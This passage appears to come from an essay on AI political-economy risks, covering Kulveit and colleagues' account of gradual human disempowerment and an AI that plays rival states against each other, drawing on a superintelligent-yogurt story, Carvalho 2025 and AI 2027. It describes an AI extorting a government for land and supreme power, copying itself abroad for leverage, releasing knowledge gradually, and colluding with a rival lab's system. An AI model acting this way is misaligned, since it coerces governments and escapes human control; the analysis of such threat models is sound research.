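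If AI systems could do most of this work more cheaply, a company that insisted on human judgment would lose business to one that did not. Wages would shrink as a share of income, and people would have less influence over what the economy produced. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, much as Yuan Shikai needed his parliament less once foreign loans helped pay his soldiers. Companies could spend their profits on lobbying against any rule that slowed the change. Each step might look sensible to whoever took it, and economic growth could hide the overall effect for years.

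Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher way that people could lose economic power to AI. In the milder one, people stay rich through investments or government payments but no longer decide much. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford. Rivalry among AI systems would not protect people from either outcome and might cause both, since competition pushes each company to replace its human staff with AI. Making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough to prevent these outcomes, because the owners would face the same pressure.

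No experiment supports this argument, and it depends heavily on how completely AI can replace people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete in almost every kind of mental work. If some essential jobs still needed people, those workers could strike and would keep the leverage that strikes give them now. Share ownership could also preserve some influence. A pension fund that owned shares in many AI companies could vote on how they behaved, although it might well rely on an AI system for advice.

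### An AI system that plays states against each other

The weaker party in a negotiation can also be an AI system. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) opens with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which scientists accidentally create a superintelligent yogurt. The yogurt offers to solve the United States' problems in exchange for a hundred-year lease on Ohio, one year longer than Germany's lease at Jiaozhou. It threatens to give its knowledge to China if the government refuses, and the government agrees to the lease. Later the yogurt gives the government a plan to pay off the national debt and warns that any deviation will wreck the economy. Officials deviate from the plan, the economy collapses, and the yogurt demands supreme power in return for a rescue.

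The yogurt in John Scalzi's story "When the Yogurt Took Over" has what Li Hongzhang wanted, two strong states that each fear what the other will gain. If the Americans refuse its terms, it can go to China, and they know it. A real AI system could use this tactic only if it could reach the other country, either by sending a copy of itself or by passing on what it knew. A government could try to prevent this by guarding the computers on which the system ran. It could also agree with its rival that neither would grant an AI system territory, money or legal powers, so the system would have nobody else to turn to.

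Such a pact would be as fragile as an agreement among banks not to undercut one another. A government that secretly accepted the system's offer might gain a decisive military advantage, and its rival might not find out in time. The system could also sell the same knowledge to both sides, which it could not do with a lease. But it would lose its leverage once it handed the knowledge over, so it would do better to release it a little at a time.

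Carvalho thinks the yogurt represents the human elite that will own powerful AI, and that most viewers misread the story. For him the question is "who controls those who control the AI". He imagines a few large companies that could punish a whole country by cutting off its access to essential software. Such a company could also tell Washington that any limit on its work would help Beijing.

An AI system might not need to threaten anyone. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders refuse to slow down because they fear falling behind China's DeepCent. Their refusal gives their own system the time and trust it needs to make a deal with DeepCent's system.
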